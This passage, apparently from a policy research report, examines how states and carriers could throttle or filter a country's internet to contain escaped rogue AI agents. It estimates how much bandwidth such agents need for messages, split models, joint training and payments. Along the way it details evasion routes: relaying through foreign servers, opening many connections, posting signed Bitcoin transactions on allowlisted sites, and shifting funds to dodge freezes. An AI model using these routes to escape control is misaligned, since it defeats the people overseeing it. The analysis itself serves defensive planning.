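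The other way is to limit how much data every line may send abroad. The equipment only has to count bytes. At 1 gigabyte a day, a 119-gigabyte file would take 119 days to leave over one line. Nguyen and colleagues observed that people upload little data when they watch video or download files, so many households would hardly notice such a limit. Companies that store backups abroad would notice at once and ask for exemptions, which agents could exploit. The limit would also have to cover downloads to keep weights from coming in, and then it would affect anyone who watches foreign video.

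Limiting volume looks like the better choice for model weights, since it works whether or not anyone can recognise an agent, but it does almost nothing about messages. Blocking destinations can stop only the messages that pass through a blocked service. Classifiers are probably best used to give investigators leads, because a false alarm then takes up some of an investigator's time instead of cutting off an innocent user.

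## Who could impose a partial measure on an unwilling state

Iran and Russia restricted their own networks. States that wanted to restrict an unwilling country would have to act from the foreign end of its links, where private companies in many countries own most of the equipment. The closest precedent is from 2022, when some of these companies cut off Russian networks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine's government asked for much more.

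### What outsiders operate

Most networks reach the wider internet by buying transit, a service in which a larger network (the carrier) passes the customer's packets to and from everyone else. The largest carriers don't buy transit and exchange traffic with one another for free. Networks can also peer, connecting directly to exchange only their own customers' traffic. Many do this at internet exchanges, where hundreds of networks plug into shared switches.

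| Operator | What it can see | What it can restrict | How traffic can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit carrier | Addresses, sizes and timing of packets on the links it sells | The speed of a link, listed addresses, some protocols | Another carrier |
| Neighbour or cable-landing state | The same, on every link through its territory | The same, by ordering all operators there to act | Another border or cable, or a satellite |
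| Internet exchange | How much data each member sends and receives | Whether a member has a port, and its speed | Another exchange, a private link or transit |
| Cloud, hosting or payment company | The customer's account and address, and what the customer does on the service | Who may use its own service, and how much | A rival company, or a relay in a third country |

Speed is the easiest setting for a transit carrier to change. Each customer connects through a port on the carrier's equipment, and the carrier can run that port at a lower speed or police it with a token bucket. The carrier can also discard packets to or from listed addresses. Tiered access is much harder, because the carrier doesn't know which subscriber is behind an address.

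A limit on a whole link leaves the unwilling government some control over who uses the remaining capacity. Outgoing packets wait in the domestic operator's equipment before they reach the carrier's port, so the operator can choose which to send first. The government could have the operator give the agents' data centre priority and make hospitals wait. The carrier can prioritise incoming packets in the same way, but only if it can tell whose they are.

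### The carriers that left Russia

Cogent, an American company and one of the world's largest carriers, told its Russian customers on 3 March 2022 that it would end their service at 17:00 GMT the next day. It cited sanctions and the security situation. Madory (2022) reports in *Updated* that Cogent also said it would power off equipment that customers kept in its data centres and disconnect the servers they rented. A carrier that also rents out servers can thus restrict both the links and some of the servers they lead to.

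The mobile operator VEON and Transtelecom, which runs a national fibre network, lost their Cogent service at 17:05. Three days later, the state operator Rostelecom and the mobile operator MegaFon still had theirs. Routing data from ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, showed Cogent carrying Rostelecom's traffic on 8 March. Large Russian providers often connect to foreign carriers at exchange points outside Russia, so the carriers could have closed these connections without access to equipment in Russia.

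Madory (2022) reported in *Internet impacts due to the war in Ukraine* that by October Cogent had disconnected only a handful of Russian networks. VEON was reconnected within about a week, and Rostelecom never lost its service. Lumen, the largest seller of transit to Russia, had announced on 7 March that it would sell no new services there, but it kept serving Russia's main operators. Madory concluded that the announcement had "no practical effect" and that Russia was still well connected to the rest of the world.

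LACNIC's *How Is Russia Connected To The Wider Internet?* counts the direct connections that three large carriers lost and gained between 1 February and 19 March. Cogent lost eight and gained none, and Lumen lost seven and gained two. The Swedish carrier Arelion lost 13 and gained six, although LACNIC mentions public statements about limiting service only from Cogent and Lumen. These counts don't show how much data each connection carried, and one link to Rostelecom could matter more than several to small providers. LACNIC expected some effects to come later, because transit contracts typically run for a year.

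Traffic moved easily because large networks buy transit from several carriers. When one carrier disconnects a customer, the routes through that carrier disappear, and other networks switch to the customer's remaining routes, usually within minutes. Rostelecom could still have used Vodafone, Telecom Italia Sparkle, Lumen and Arelion if Cogent had disconnected it. The switch doesn't replace the lost capacity, so the remaining links can become congested, as Madory warned when Cogent made its announcement.

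Some of the harm fell outside Russia. VEON and Transtelecom also sell transit to networks in Central Asia, so Cogent's withdrawal affected Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Disconnecting Rostelecom would have affected Iran, Azerbaijan and Belarus as well.

These events are weak evidence of what governments could achieve by force of law, because no government ordered the carriers to leave and the law mostly allowed them to stay. Badiei's *Sanctions and the Internet* documents that the European Union exempted money and resources needed for communications with Russia from its asset freeze, and that Britain issued a licence for civilian telecommunications. American rules authorise transactions for sending and receiving telecommunications even with Iran. Rostelecom's four other carriers named above were from Britain, Italy, the United States and Sweden, all of which had imposed sanctions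 on Russia. Their governments could probably have ordered much deeper cuts, and might do so if they believed that a rogue AI threatened their own countries.

### Exchanges, neighbours and landing states

The London Internet Exchange (LINX), which connects more than 950 networks, cut off MegaFon and Rostelecom on 11 March 2022. DatacenterDynamics' *London Internet Exchange disconnects Megafon and Rostelecom* quotes LINX's chairman as saying that the board had taken legal advice about sanctions on named people and the companies they control. Sanctions written for other purposes were therefore enough to get two networks disconnected from the exchange.

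The loss may not have mattered much. MegaFon said that its traffic through London had already fallen a lot and that it had planned to leave in 2022, according to GSMinfo's *Російських операторів відключили ще від однієї точки обміну інтернет-трафіком*. A company has a motive to play down such a loss, but a network that loses a port can join another exchange, buy more transit or set up a private link. Badiei notes that private links also depend on other companies to house the equipment and connect the cables. If those companies also refuse, replacing the port takes longer.

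A neighbouring state can go further than any single exchange or carrier, because it can order every operator on its territory to apply the same limit. The effect depends on how many other routes out the target country has. In late 2022 the US administration urged the regulator to refuse permission for a new undersea cable between Cuba and the United States, but Cuba could still pursue another. The French operator Orange and Cuba's state operator announced that they had all the permits for a cable to Martinique. In Badiei's account, Pakistan's largest fixed-line operator built a link to Iran but never used it, because its equipment supplier wouldn't allow the equipment to carry Iranian business.

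An upstream network can impose filtering on users who have no other route to the internet, as happened in the Ukrainian city of Kherson under Russian occupation. All the city's internet providers switched to Russian transit from 1 June 2022. According to Cloudflare, traffic from some networks there passed through Russia between June and October and was subject to Russian content filtering. A neighbouring state usually can't force such a switch as an occupying army can, but a landlocked country with only one usable neighbour would be in a similar position to Kherson, and much easier to restrict than Russia.

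### Ukraine's request to ICANN

Ukraine's government wanted measures that would affect the whole of Russia. On 28 February 2022 its digital minister wrote to ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and numerical addresses (Fedorov, 2022). He asked it to revoke Russia's domain endings, such as .ru, to help revoke the certificates that let browsers verify Russian websites, and to shut down the root servers in Moscow and Saint Petersburg. He also planned to ask RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates addresses in Europe and the Middle East, to withdraw the addresses of all its Russian members.

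ICANN refused Ukraine's request to cut Russia off on 2 March. Its president, Göran Marby, wrote that it had "no sanction-levying authority", according to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off from the domain*. ICANN's *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine* explains that its work on national domain endings consists mainly of validating requests from within the country concerned. RIPE NCC also refused.

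Even if they had agreed, neither organisation could have imposed a partial measure like those in Iran or Russia. Traffic doesn't pass through the records they maintain, so they can't slow a link or cap a connection. They could only make destinations harder to find, or make other network operators less willing to carry traffic to those destinations.

### A proposal for narrow blocklists

On 10 March 2022, 36 signatories, mostly network engineers and internet policy figures, proposed narrower measures than Ukraine's in an open letter. They included three members of the European Parliament, a current ICANN director, ICANN's founding president and Madory. Groothuis, Woodcock and colleagues (2022) argued in *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions* that disconnecting a population is disproportionate because it cuts people off from information that might turn them against the war. They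 also thought most of Ukraine's proposals would fail for technical reasons.

| Measure | Their main objection |
|---|---|
| Remove .ru and the other Russian domain endings | It would mostly hurt civilians, since the military is unlikely to depend on foreign name servers |
| Revoke website certificates | Hundreds of organisations issue them, and governments control some of these |
| Shut down root servers in Russia | The servers only hold copies of a public file |
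| Withdraw addresses from Russian networks | The networks could keep using them |
| Alter the signed records that show who may announce an address (not in Ukraine's request) | Networks might stop using the records, which would weaken security everywhere |

The objection about certificates proved right when Russia set up its own issuer after Western issuers stopped serving Russian domains. In *Network Responses to Russia's Invasion of Ukraine in 2022*, Ramesh, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2023) studied 3,722 domains with certificates from that issuer.

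The objection about addresses is less certain. Badiei writes that deregistering addresses could take entire providers offline. Whether it would depends on how many networks check the registries' records before they accept a route. When the Russian provider RTComm announced a range of Twitter's addresses to the world for 45 minutes on 28 March 2022, networks that checked the signed records rejected the announcement. Altering the records could therefore block a country's routes in networks that check them, but other networks would keep accepting those routes.

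Groothuis and colleagues proposed a public list of addresses and domain names belonging to the Russian military and propaganda agencies, if the internet community agreed to sanction them. Operators could subscribe to two automatic feeds, one listing addresses for routers to block and the other listing domain names for name-lookup servers not to answer for. Many operators already block spam and malicious software this way. In *The role of Internet governance in sanctions* (2022), Woodcock, who heads the internet infrastructure organisation Packet Clearing House, wrote that he expected the feeds to be empty 99% of the time.

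The signatories considered this system free of significant costs or risks. That seems too optimistic, because harmless sites often share an address with a listed one. Few networks seem to have adopted the system. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (Kristoff, Müller and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence of wide deployment and no consensus about how to deploy it. Niels ten Oever, a co-author, had signed the open letter, so the paper isn't simply the work of opponents.

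A similar list could name the addresses of data centres where investigators had found rogue agents. Subscribers would block those addresses and leave the rest of the country connected. Agents could evade such a block more easily than a propaganda agency, which needs an address that its audience can find. They can work from any machine they control, so they could pass their traffic through an unlisted server elsewhere in the country. An unwilling government could also give the data centre new addresses. The proposed process relies on open deliberation and consensus, which might take longer than agents need to move.

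### Refusing service at the destination

The European Union tried binding rules instead of a voluntary list. In March 2022 it banned the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik, and it later banned others. Internet providers had to work out the technical details with little guidance from their governments.

Providers enforced the ban unevenly. Kristoff and colleagues used measurement devices on networks across Europe to look up the banned sites' addresses. For outlets in the first round of sanctions, 45% of the devices received at least one blocked answer, compared with 19% for the second round and 17% for the fourth. Most providers that blocked the sites gave false or no answers to name lookups, which users could avoid by switching to another lookup service. New copies of the banned sites often stayed reachable. For example, the German regulator listed test.rtde.live but not rtde.live, and German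 providers blocked only the first.

The most complete blocking took place at or near the destination. A company that protects websites from attack hosted two Sputnik domains, and traffic from many EU countries couldn't reach them. The company apparently checked each visitor's address and refused those from countries where sanctions applied. Using a different lookup service made no difference, because every request had to reach the company's equipment.

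Many foreign websites also refused Russian visitors. In May 2022, Ramesh and colleagues tested 8,763 popular sites from four connections in Russia and 15 in other countries, and found that 444 sites, about 5%, refused Russian users. They distinguished these refusals from Russian censorship by tracing whether each connection failed near the user or near the site.

Cloud and hosting companies could refuse connections from a country's IP addresses, and payment companies could refuse its accounts. They could also close a single suspicious account, or let a country's users read pages but not upload files. A filter that checks only the visitor's address won't stop an agent that connects through a server in another country. Checks can also block the wrong people. At least 11 of the sites that refused Russian users belonged to North American universities, which may have had students in Russia.

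### Why the position of a filter matters

Russia's filtering devices can act on single connections because they sit close to users, where each handles a limited number of lines. Outsiders can't install devices there without the host government's permission.

A foreign carrier's equipment handles the mixed, encrypted traffic of many users and has very little time for each packet. If packets average 1,000 bytes, a full link of 100 gigabits per second carries 12.5 million packets a second, which leaves 80 billionths of a second for each. The carrier may also see only one direction of a connection, since packets often leave a country through one carrier and the replies come back through another.

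The carrier can still easily limit total traffic, since it only has to count bytes at the port. Outsiders are therefore better placed to slow all of a country's traffic than to pick out the agents' traffic. Companies that receive the traffic can sort it much better, but each can protect only its own service.

Any filter also misses traffic that takes another path, like the traffic Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found bypassing Iran's gateway. A limit imposed by a foreign carrier would have the same weakness if the country had a second carrier.

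### One carrier is enough to restore capacity

Suppose a country buys 100 gigabits per second of capacity from each of ten carriers, and all ten agree to cut their links to 100 megabits per second. The total falls from 1,000 gigabits per second to 1, and the agents need at least 16 minutes to send a 119-gigabyte model file out of the country. If one carrier declines, the total is about 101 gigabits per second, and they can send it in under ten seconds.

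A carrier that refuses to apply the limit also stands to gain. A partial measure leaves the country's networks online and still paying for transit, so customers whose links have slowed will look for a faster supplier. The carrier that refuses can win their business and perhaps charge more, while the carriers that comply lose revenue. Each carrier can also reason that complying achieves nothing if another refuses. Badiei notes that there are alternatives to American and European carriers, so even if all Western governments made the limit compulsory, a carrier elsewhere could take the customers.

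Carriers would have the same incentive to break an agreement on complete disconnection, since the last remaining link would be worth even more. But violations would be easier to detect, because a carrier normally has to announce routes to the country to deliver traffic, and public monitors can spot those routes within minutes. Under a partial measure, every carrier announces routes whether or not it limits the speed, so other governments would have to test the speed of each link or inspect the carriers' equipment.

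Governments could also use money to put pressure on carriers. As Russia lost access to the international financial system in 2022, Madory suggested that its communications companies might struggle to pay foreign transit providers. Governments could block such payments deliberately, or compensate carriers for lost business. Blocking payments works only against carriers that depend on the participating countries' banks, and a non-cooperating government could pay through a friendly state.

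Participating states could also apply the limit where traffic enters their own networks, whichever carrier brought it. Packets normally keep their original source address, so operators could slow everything from the country's known addresses without the carrier's help. This would protect only the states that took part, and an agent could avoid it by sending its traffic through a rented server in a third country, because the server would replace the source address with its own.

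## How much capacity agents need to coordinate

Foreign carriers and governments can slow all of a country's traffic more easily than they can identify the agents' traffic, so it matters how much agents can still do over a slow link. Agents might send one another text, run a single model on machines in different countries, or train a model together. These activities require sending very different amounts of data.

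A useful test speed is 140 kilobits (17,500 bytes) per second, the middle of the range to which Russia slowed Twitter in 2021. The table ignores the small amount of extra data added by packet addresses and encryption. A token is a word or part of a word and takes up about 4 bytes. Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights.

| What crosses the border | Amount | Time at 140 kilobits per second |
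|---|---|---|
| A stolen password with a short note (100 tokens) | 400 bytes | 0.02 seconds |
| A change to a program (5,000 tokens) | 20 kilobytes | 1.1 seconds |
| Intermediate results for one token, if a model with 72 billion parameters is split across the border | 16 kilobytes | 0.9 seconds |
| One compressed update in the joint training of that model | 2 gigabytes | 31 hours |
| One uncompressed update for a model with 5 billion parameters | 10 gigabytes | 6.6 days |

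These times assume the agents have 140 kilobits per second in total. If the limit instead applied to each connection and the agents opened 100 connections, any transfer they could split across them would take a hundredth of the time.

### Messages, plans and code

At 4 bytes per token, the link carries about 4,400 tokens per second. A model that writes 50 tokens per second would take almost a minute and a half to write that many.

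A large group would not fill the link either. Suppose 1,200 agents, about as many as in the Hugging Face incident, were split across the border, and each wrote 1,000 tokens per hour for the others. Each message would have to cross only once, because an agent on the other side could store it for the rest to read. The whole group would need about 11 kilobits per second, or 8% of the link.

Agents that develop software together would first have to copy the existing program. At 40 bytes per line, a program of 500,000 lines is 20 megabytes and takes 19 minutes to copy. After that, they would only need to send changes, which take seconds.

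To hinder this kind of exchange by throttling alone, governments would have to limit the agents to a few kilobits per second. Applying that limit to all traffic crossing the border would have almost the same effect as cutting the country off completely.

### One model split across the border

A large model may not fit in one machine's memory. Its parameters are arranged in layers, and every token passes through the layers in order, so operators can put the first layers on one machine and the rest on another. The first machine sends its results for each token to the second, which works out the next token and sends it back.

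The results for one token are a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. Developers of the strongest closed models generally don't publish this figure, but *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives a width of 8,192 for a model with 72 billion parameters. At two bytes per number, each token requires sending 16,384 bytes across the split, so the link carries about one token per second. A connection that stalls after 16 kilobytes, like those in Russia, could carry the results for about one token before it failed.

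Reading would be an even bigger problem than writing, because every token of input also has to pass through the layers. An agent that has been working for a while may have a long record of commands and results to read. For 10,000 tokens of input, the first machine would have to send 164 megabytes before the model could write its first word, which would take 2.6 hours.

Even on much faster links, data transfers can take up more than half the running time of a model split among several machines. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, split a model of 30 billion parameters among three machines and had it answer 32 requests at once. Each step sent 416 kilobytes from one machine to the next. These transfers took 17.8% of the running time in a data centre, and 56.6% when the machines were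 in three American states, on links of 331 and 76.5 megabits per second.

Chen and colleagues then built a system that compresses the results to 313 kilobytes and keeps the processors working during transfers. At 20 megabits per second, it produced 67 tokens per second, or about two for each of the 32 requests. That was 1.76 times the speed of an earlier system, Petals. At 140 kilobits per second, the compressed data would take 18 seconds to cross the border, so each answer would grow by one token every 18 seconds. Even at internet speeds, Chen and colleagues recommend their system only for work where nobody is waiting, such as processing a large set of documents overnight.

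Stronger compression might make a split model usable. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the company Pluralis Research reduced the data passing between layers by a factor of up to 100. At that level, the link could carry about 107 tokens per second. But Pluralis built the compression into the model during training, so agents probably couldn't apply it to an ordinary downloaded model.

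Agents would seldom need to split a model across a border. If one machine is too small, they can use several in the same country, where the domestic network is still fast. *Parallax* (2025), a system for running models on volunteers' machines, accounts for the speed of each link when it assigns layers to machines. Agents could do the same and avoid the border. A limit on cross-border traffic would matter only if neither side had enough memory for a whole model.

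### Training a model together

Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. When several machines train one model in the ordinary way, each has its own copy and works through different examples, and the machines average their calculated changes after every step. For a model with 5 billion parameters at two bytes each, one machine's changes come to 10 gigabytes, which would take 6.6 days to transfer at the test speed. Epoch AI calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way would take 5,000 years even on home connections that upload at 60 megabits per second.

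DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets sites that are training a model together exchange updates much less often. Each site trains on its own for many steps, then sends only the total change to its copy of the model since the last exchange. The sites average their changes and continue from the same point. Epoch AI reports that they can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of sites, and going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the computing power.

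Lidin and colleagues trained the model Covenant-72B on 1.1 trillion tokens over the ordinary internet. An average of 17 sites contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. The sites alternated between computing for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for 70 seconds, so the processors were busy 94.5% of the time.

The updates were small because of SparseLoCo, a method from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). Out of every 4,096 changes, a site sent only the 64 largest, rounded to 2 bits each. It also sent 12 bits per change to give its position, and saved whatever it left out for later rounds. The average for the whole model is

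64 × (2 + 12) ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter

which makes about 2 gigabytes for 72 billion parameters. Lidin and colleagues say that each site could upload at no more than 110 megabits per second, but at that speed 2 gigabytes takes 143 seconds, twice the time they report for the whole exchange. Either the links were faster than that or the measured time left out part of the upload.

At 140 kilobits per second, one update takes 31 hours to upload. The run needed about 5,500 rounds, judging by the amount of text the sites processed per round. At that speed, a site inside the restricted country would have needed nearly 20 years just to upload its share.

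The lowest requirement is for a Google system designed to keep training when sites fail. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) calculated the bandwidth two data centres would need to train a 5-billion-parameter model if each step took five seconds and the processors could sit idle half the time. Ordinary training would need 9.5 gigabits per second, and their method would need 0.03 if it rounded each change to 4 bits. In a real run, eight sites across the United States trained a 12-billion-parameter model about as fast as they would have in one place, while ordinary training over the same distances was more than ten times slower.

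Other researchers have reduced how much data machines exchange or how long they wait. *DiLoCoX* (2025) compresses updates for a very large model. *NoLoCo* (2025) and *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) have each machine average its changes with only a few others. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) divides one long text among several machines and compresses what they exchange. *SPICE* (2026) sends only some of the parameters each time.

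| Work | Largest model, in parameters | Slowest link | Multiple of 140 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues (calculated) | 5 billion | 30 megabits per second | 210 |
| *NoLoCo* | 6.8 billion | 100 megabits per second | 710 |
| Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion | 110 megabits per second (upload) | 790 |
| *Mixtures of Subspaces* | 0.8 billion | 300 megabits per second | 2,100 |
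| *DiLoCoX* | 107 billion | 1 gigabit per second | 7,100 |
| *SPICE* | 0.55 billion | 1 gigabit per second | 7,100 |

Some newer methods let machines keep computing during an exchange. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) lets them compute throughout the exchange without leaving any machine with an outdated model, in tests with up to 16 machines and 0.5 billion parameters. But this eliminates waiting only if the exchange takes no longer than the computing. For Covenant-72B, machines would compute for 20 minutes and then wait for the rest of a 31-hour upload.

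A limit of 140 kilobits per second on the agents' total traffic would therefore rule out joint training of a large new model. The same limit on each connection might not, because about 215 connections would together provide the 30 megabits per second in the table. Access to processors could limit agents more than bandwidth does. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the largest models of the time.

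### Small improvements to a shared model

Improving a model that both sides already have requires sending much less data. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Some machines can generate attempts while others, the trainers, update the weights. The attempts are text, so they take little capacity to send, but sending the new weights back takes much more.

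Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights stay the same from one training step to the next. The changes are usually so small that they disappear when the machine rounds each weight to the precision it uses to run the model. A trainer can therefore send only the weights that did change. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduces each transfer from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, and the time at 140 kilobits per second from nine days to 2.2 hours. A run of 400 steps, the length of their experiments, would take 37 days if the trainer sent new weights after every step, which is slow but might be feasible for agents that nobody can switch off.

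Another family of methods, called evolution strategies, could need even less data. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), a computer makes many variants of a model by adding random numbers to its weights, scores each variant, and moves the model towards those that did well. *DART-ES* (2026) spreads the scoring over several machines that start with identical weights. A random-number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed, so any machine that knows a variant's seed can recreate that variant. The machines therefore need to exchange only seeds and scores. At 8 bytes per variant, a round with 1,000 variants requires 8 kilobytes of data, which crosses the link in half a second. This is an estimate from the algorithm, not a measurement, but Kopyshevskiy and colleagues also list methods that send single numbers and rebuild the changes from shared seeds.

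What a model learns can take up very little data. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a 7.6-billion-parameter model at mathematics while training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The model's average score on six tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when other researchers trained all of its parameters. Anyone with the same model and fixed settings could apply those 13 numbers.

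It isn't clear how widely this works. Learning from worked examples instead of scores took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same result. Morris and colleagues also mention that this family of models may have been trained on similar problems originally, so the 13 numbers might mostly bring out an ability that was already there. Finding the numbers also takes far more computing than sending them. Still, these results suggest that agents don't always need to exchange gigabytes to learn from one another. A slow link would keep them from building a large new model together, but they could probably still share some improvements to an existing one.

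### Delay and interruption

Restrictions can also make messages late or break the link for hours at a time. The tolerances below are rough estimates.

| Task across the border | Delay it can tolerate |
|---|---|
| Sharing research notes or changes to software | Days |
| Sharing a stolen password or a newly found software flaw | Until somebody changes the password or fixes the flaw |
| Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | A few training steps |
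| Directing a break-in command by command | Seconds to minutes per command |
| Trading on short-lived price differences | Often less than a second |
| Steering a drone or robot | A fraction of a second |

A message board like the one agents used in OpenAI's tests tolerates delay well, because the writer and the reader don't have to be online at the same time. If a border link failed every night, agents using such a board would get some messages the next morning.

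A break-in is different because the agent needs to see the result of one command before it chooses the next. If a break-in takes 200 commands, and each command and each result needs a second to cross the border, the delay adds less than seven minutes. If each needs an hour, the delay adds almost 17 days, during which the defenders may notice the intruder or change something the intruder relies on. Ordinary throttling would hardly hinder a break-in, because it adds seconds at most to such short messages, but frequent long interruptions would hinder it.

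Trading and remote control fail sooner. An agent that sees prices a minute late will often find the price difference gone. A drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 5 metres during a half-second delay. Anyone steering it from abroad also needs video, which a connection of 140 kilobits per second can carry only at very low quality.

Agents could avoid most of these delays if a copy outside the country did the urgent work. That copy could break into a foreign company at full speed, with only occasional instructions from inside the restricted country. Delay would hinder the agents much only if they had no capable copy near the target.

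Training can tolerate short interruptions. Epoch AI reports that in reinforcement learning, machines often generate attempts with a model two to five steps out of date. In the system that Douillard and colleagues built, the other sites continue when one stalls, and the stalled site receives the updates it missed when it comes back.

After a long absence, however, a site has to copy the current state of the training from another site. This state is about three times the size of the model, so for a model with 5 billion parameters at two bytes each, it is 30 gigabytes. Copying that at 140 kilobits per second would take 20 days, but the system allows only the time it takes to run 24 training steps. A slow link with occasional long interruptions would therefore shut a site out of the training.

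A model split across the border stops as soon as the link fails, because each token depends on the one before it.

### How much copies of one model need to exchange

How much rogue agents would have to coordinate depends on what they are trying to do. In a rogue-replication variant of the scenario *AI 2027*, self-copying AIs spread from mid-2026 and cause one crisis after another. Agents can cause such crises without coordinating, since each can break into servers, earn money and copy itself on its own. The scenario's starting date has passed, and in 2026 Sourbut still described full escape as hypothetical.

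*What if Agent-4 breaks out?* considers a single, much more capable system that escapes after discovering a plan to shut it down. If copies of such a system shared an aim, such as keeping several governments from acting against them, they would have to divide up tasks and coordinate the timing of some actions. The post compares scenarios without claiming which is most plausible.

Some would object that even these copies hardly need to communicate. They have the same training, so they know the same things and tend to reason alike. A copy could often predict what the others would do by asking what it would do in their place. They could also agree on a plan before anyone cut the link, including what each group should do on a certain date or after a certain event.

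People also coordinate without communicating. Two friends who lose each other in a city may both go to the main station, because each expects the other to think of it. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious choices focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies them in games where different language models play together and win a prize only if they make the same choice without communicating. Copies of one model should match more easily, at least if they have similar instructions and information.

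But copies often need to make different choices to coordinate. If 1,000 copies each conclude that the same server is the best target, 999 of them waste their effort. A plan made in advance could give each copy its own share of the targets, but it would become outdated as some copies were shut down and others appeared. The copies would also have different experiences after they separated, so they would gradually get worse at predicting each other.

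Copies also can't infer from their shared training what another copy has discovered since. If one steals a password or learns that investigators have found one of the group's servers, it has to send that information to the copies on the other side.

If 1,000 copies each sent one 100-token report across the border every hour, they would use about 0.9 kilobits per second, less than 1% of a link throttled to 140 kilobits per second. So even if copies need to exchange more than the objection suggests, throttling to that speed wouldn't stop them.

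The objection matters more for complete disconnection. If it is right, copies inside and outside the country could keep following a common plan for some time. But neither group would learn what the other had discovered, so the group inside might keep trying to exploit a flaw that software makers abroad had already fixed, or work for weeks on a target that the other group had already broken into.

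## Payments over a restricted connection

Agents on a slow link may still need money to rent servers, buy stolen passwords or pay people. A payment is a short instruction to change a record, so throttling hardly affects it. Destination filters can hinder it more, and so can a company that refuses to carry it out.

### How much data a payment needs

Bitcoin, the oldest cryptocurrency, records payments in a blockchain, a public file that thousands of computers called nodes check and pass on. The payer doesn't need an account with anyone. The payer's software writes a transaction, signs it with a private key (a secret number that controls the coins) and sends it to any node. Computers called miners gather transactions into blocks and add a block to the blockchain about every ten minutes.

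A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually at one dollar per token. Most stablecoins run on blockchains such as Ethereum and Tron. An agent could also pay by card or bank transfer by sending an instruction to a payment company's computers.

The sizes below are approximate. The figure for a payment service is a rough estimate that includes opening an encrypted connection.

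| What crosses the border | Size | Time at 140 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Bitcoin transaction | 220 bytes | 0.01 seconds |
| Stablecoin transfer on Ethereum | 180 bytes | 0.01 seconds |
| Stablecoin transfer on Tron | 350 bytes | 0.02 seconds |
| Instruction to a payment service, with the reply | 10 kilobytes | 0.6 seconds |
| A year of Bitcoin block headers | 4.2 megabytes | 4 minutes |
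| The whole Bitcoin blockchain | More than 700 gigabytes | More than 15 months |

The headers let an agent check that somebody has paid it without storing the whole blockchain. Each block has an 80-byte header containing a fingerprint of the previous header and another of all the block's transactions. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if the data behind it changes. At 144 blocks a day, a year of headers takes up about 4.2 megabytes.

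The agent also needs proof that a block contains its payment. Miners compute the fingerprint of all the transactions by combining the individual fingerprints in pairs, then repeating this with the results until one is left. A block with 4,000 transactions needs 12 rounds, because 2¹² is 4,096. A node can prove the payment is there by sending 12 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, 384 bytes in all.

This light check relies on miners having rejected invalid transactions. A full node checks every transaction itself, so it has to download the whole blockchain. The blockchain is the only item in the table that throttling would seriously delay, but agents can do without it or copy it from someone in the same country who has it. They could then keep their copy up to date over the slow link, since it carries 10.5 megabytes in ten minutes and a Bitcoin block can't exceed 4 megabytes.

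Even at 1 kilobit per second, a simple Bitcoin transaction takes less than two seconds to send. A 16-kilobyte cap like Russia's would let through any single payment in the table. But the cap would break an online shop's checkout page, which can be several megabytes, so agents would need sellers that take orders directly from software.

### What a destination filter can stop

An allowlist that leaves out exchanges, payment services and blockchain nodes prevents agents from contacting them directly. This is a serious obstacle to card and bank payments but a weaker one to Bitcoin, because a signed transaction can reach a node by any route. Altering the amount or recipient would invalidate the signature, so the agent doesn't have to trust whoever passes the transaction on. As text, the transaction is about 440 characters long, so an agent could post it on any listed site that accepts comments,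 and a copy of the agent abroad could submit it to a node.

The copy abroad could also hold the private key and make the payment itself, so that only a request such as "rent another server" has to cross the border. Coins can arrive at an agent's address even while its whole country is offline, because the sender and the miners can all be abroad. The agent can't see or spend them until it has some connection.

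### Who can refuse or freeze a payment

| Step | Who can stop it |
|---|---|
| Holding bitcoin with one's own key | Nobody, unless they get the key |
| Sending bitcoin | All the miners together; if one refuses, another can include the transaction |
| Holding or sending a stablecoin | The issuer, if it has kept the power to freeze addresses |
| Changing cryptocurrency into ordinary money | The exchange or its bank |
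| Paying by card or bank transfer | The bank, the card network or the payment service |
| Renting a server | The hosting company |

Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, can freeze tokens because a program on the blockchain records who owns them. Tether holds a key that lets it add an address to a blocklist, and the program then rejects transfers from that address. This works wherever the owner is and needs no equipment at a border. In April 2026 Tether froze $344 million in wallets that American authorities linked to Iran's central bank, according to InternetUA's summary of a Financial Times report (2026).

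A stablecoin issuer can freeze an address only after somebody identifies it. An agent can create a new address in a fraction of a second and move its money there before the issuer acts. Investigators can follow the transfer because the blockchain is public, but they need a known address to start from. An agent can also reduce the risk of a freeze by keeping its savings in bitcoin and changing them into a stablecoin just before it pays.

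Exchanges and banks have more control because they usually check a customer's identity and can decline to open an account. An agent can avoid both by finding a seller who accepts bitcoin, but the seller can still refuse to serve it.

### Iranian cryptocurrency during the shutdowns

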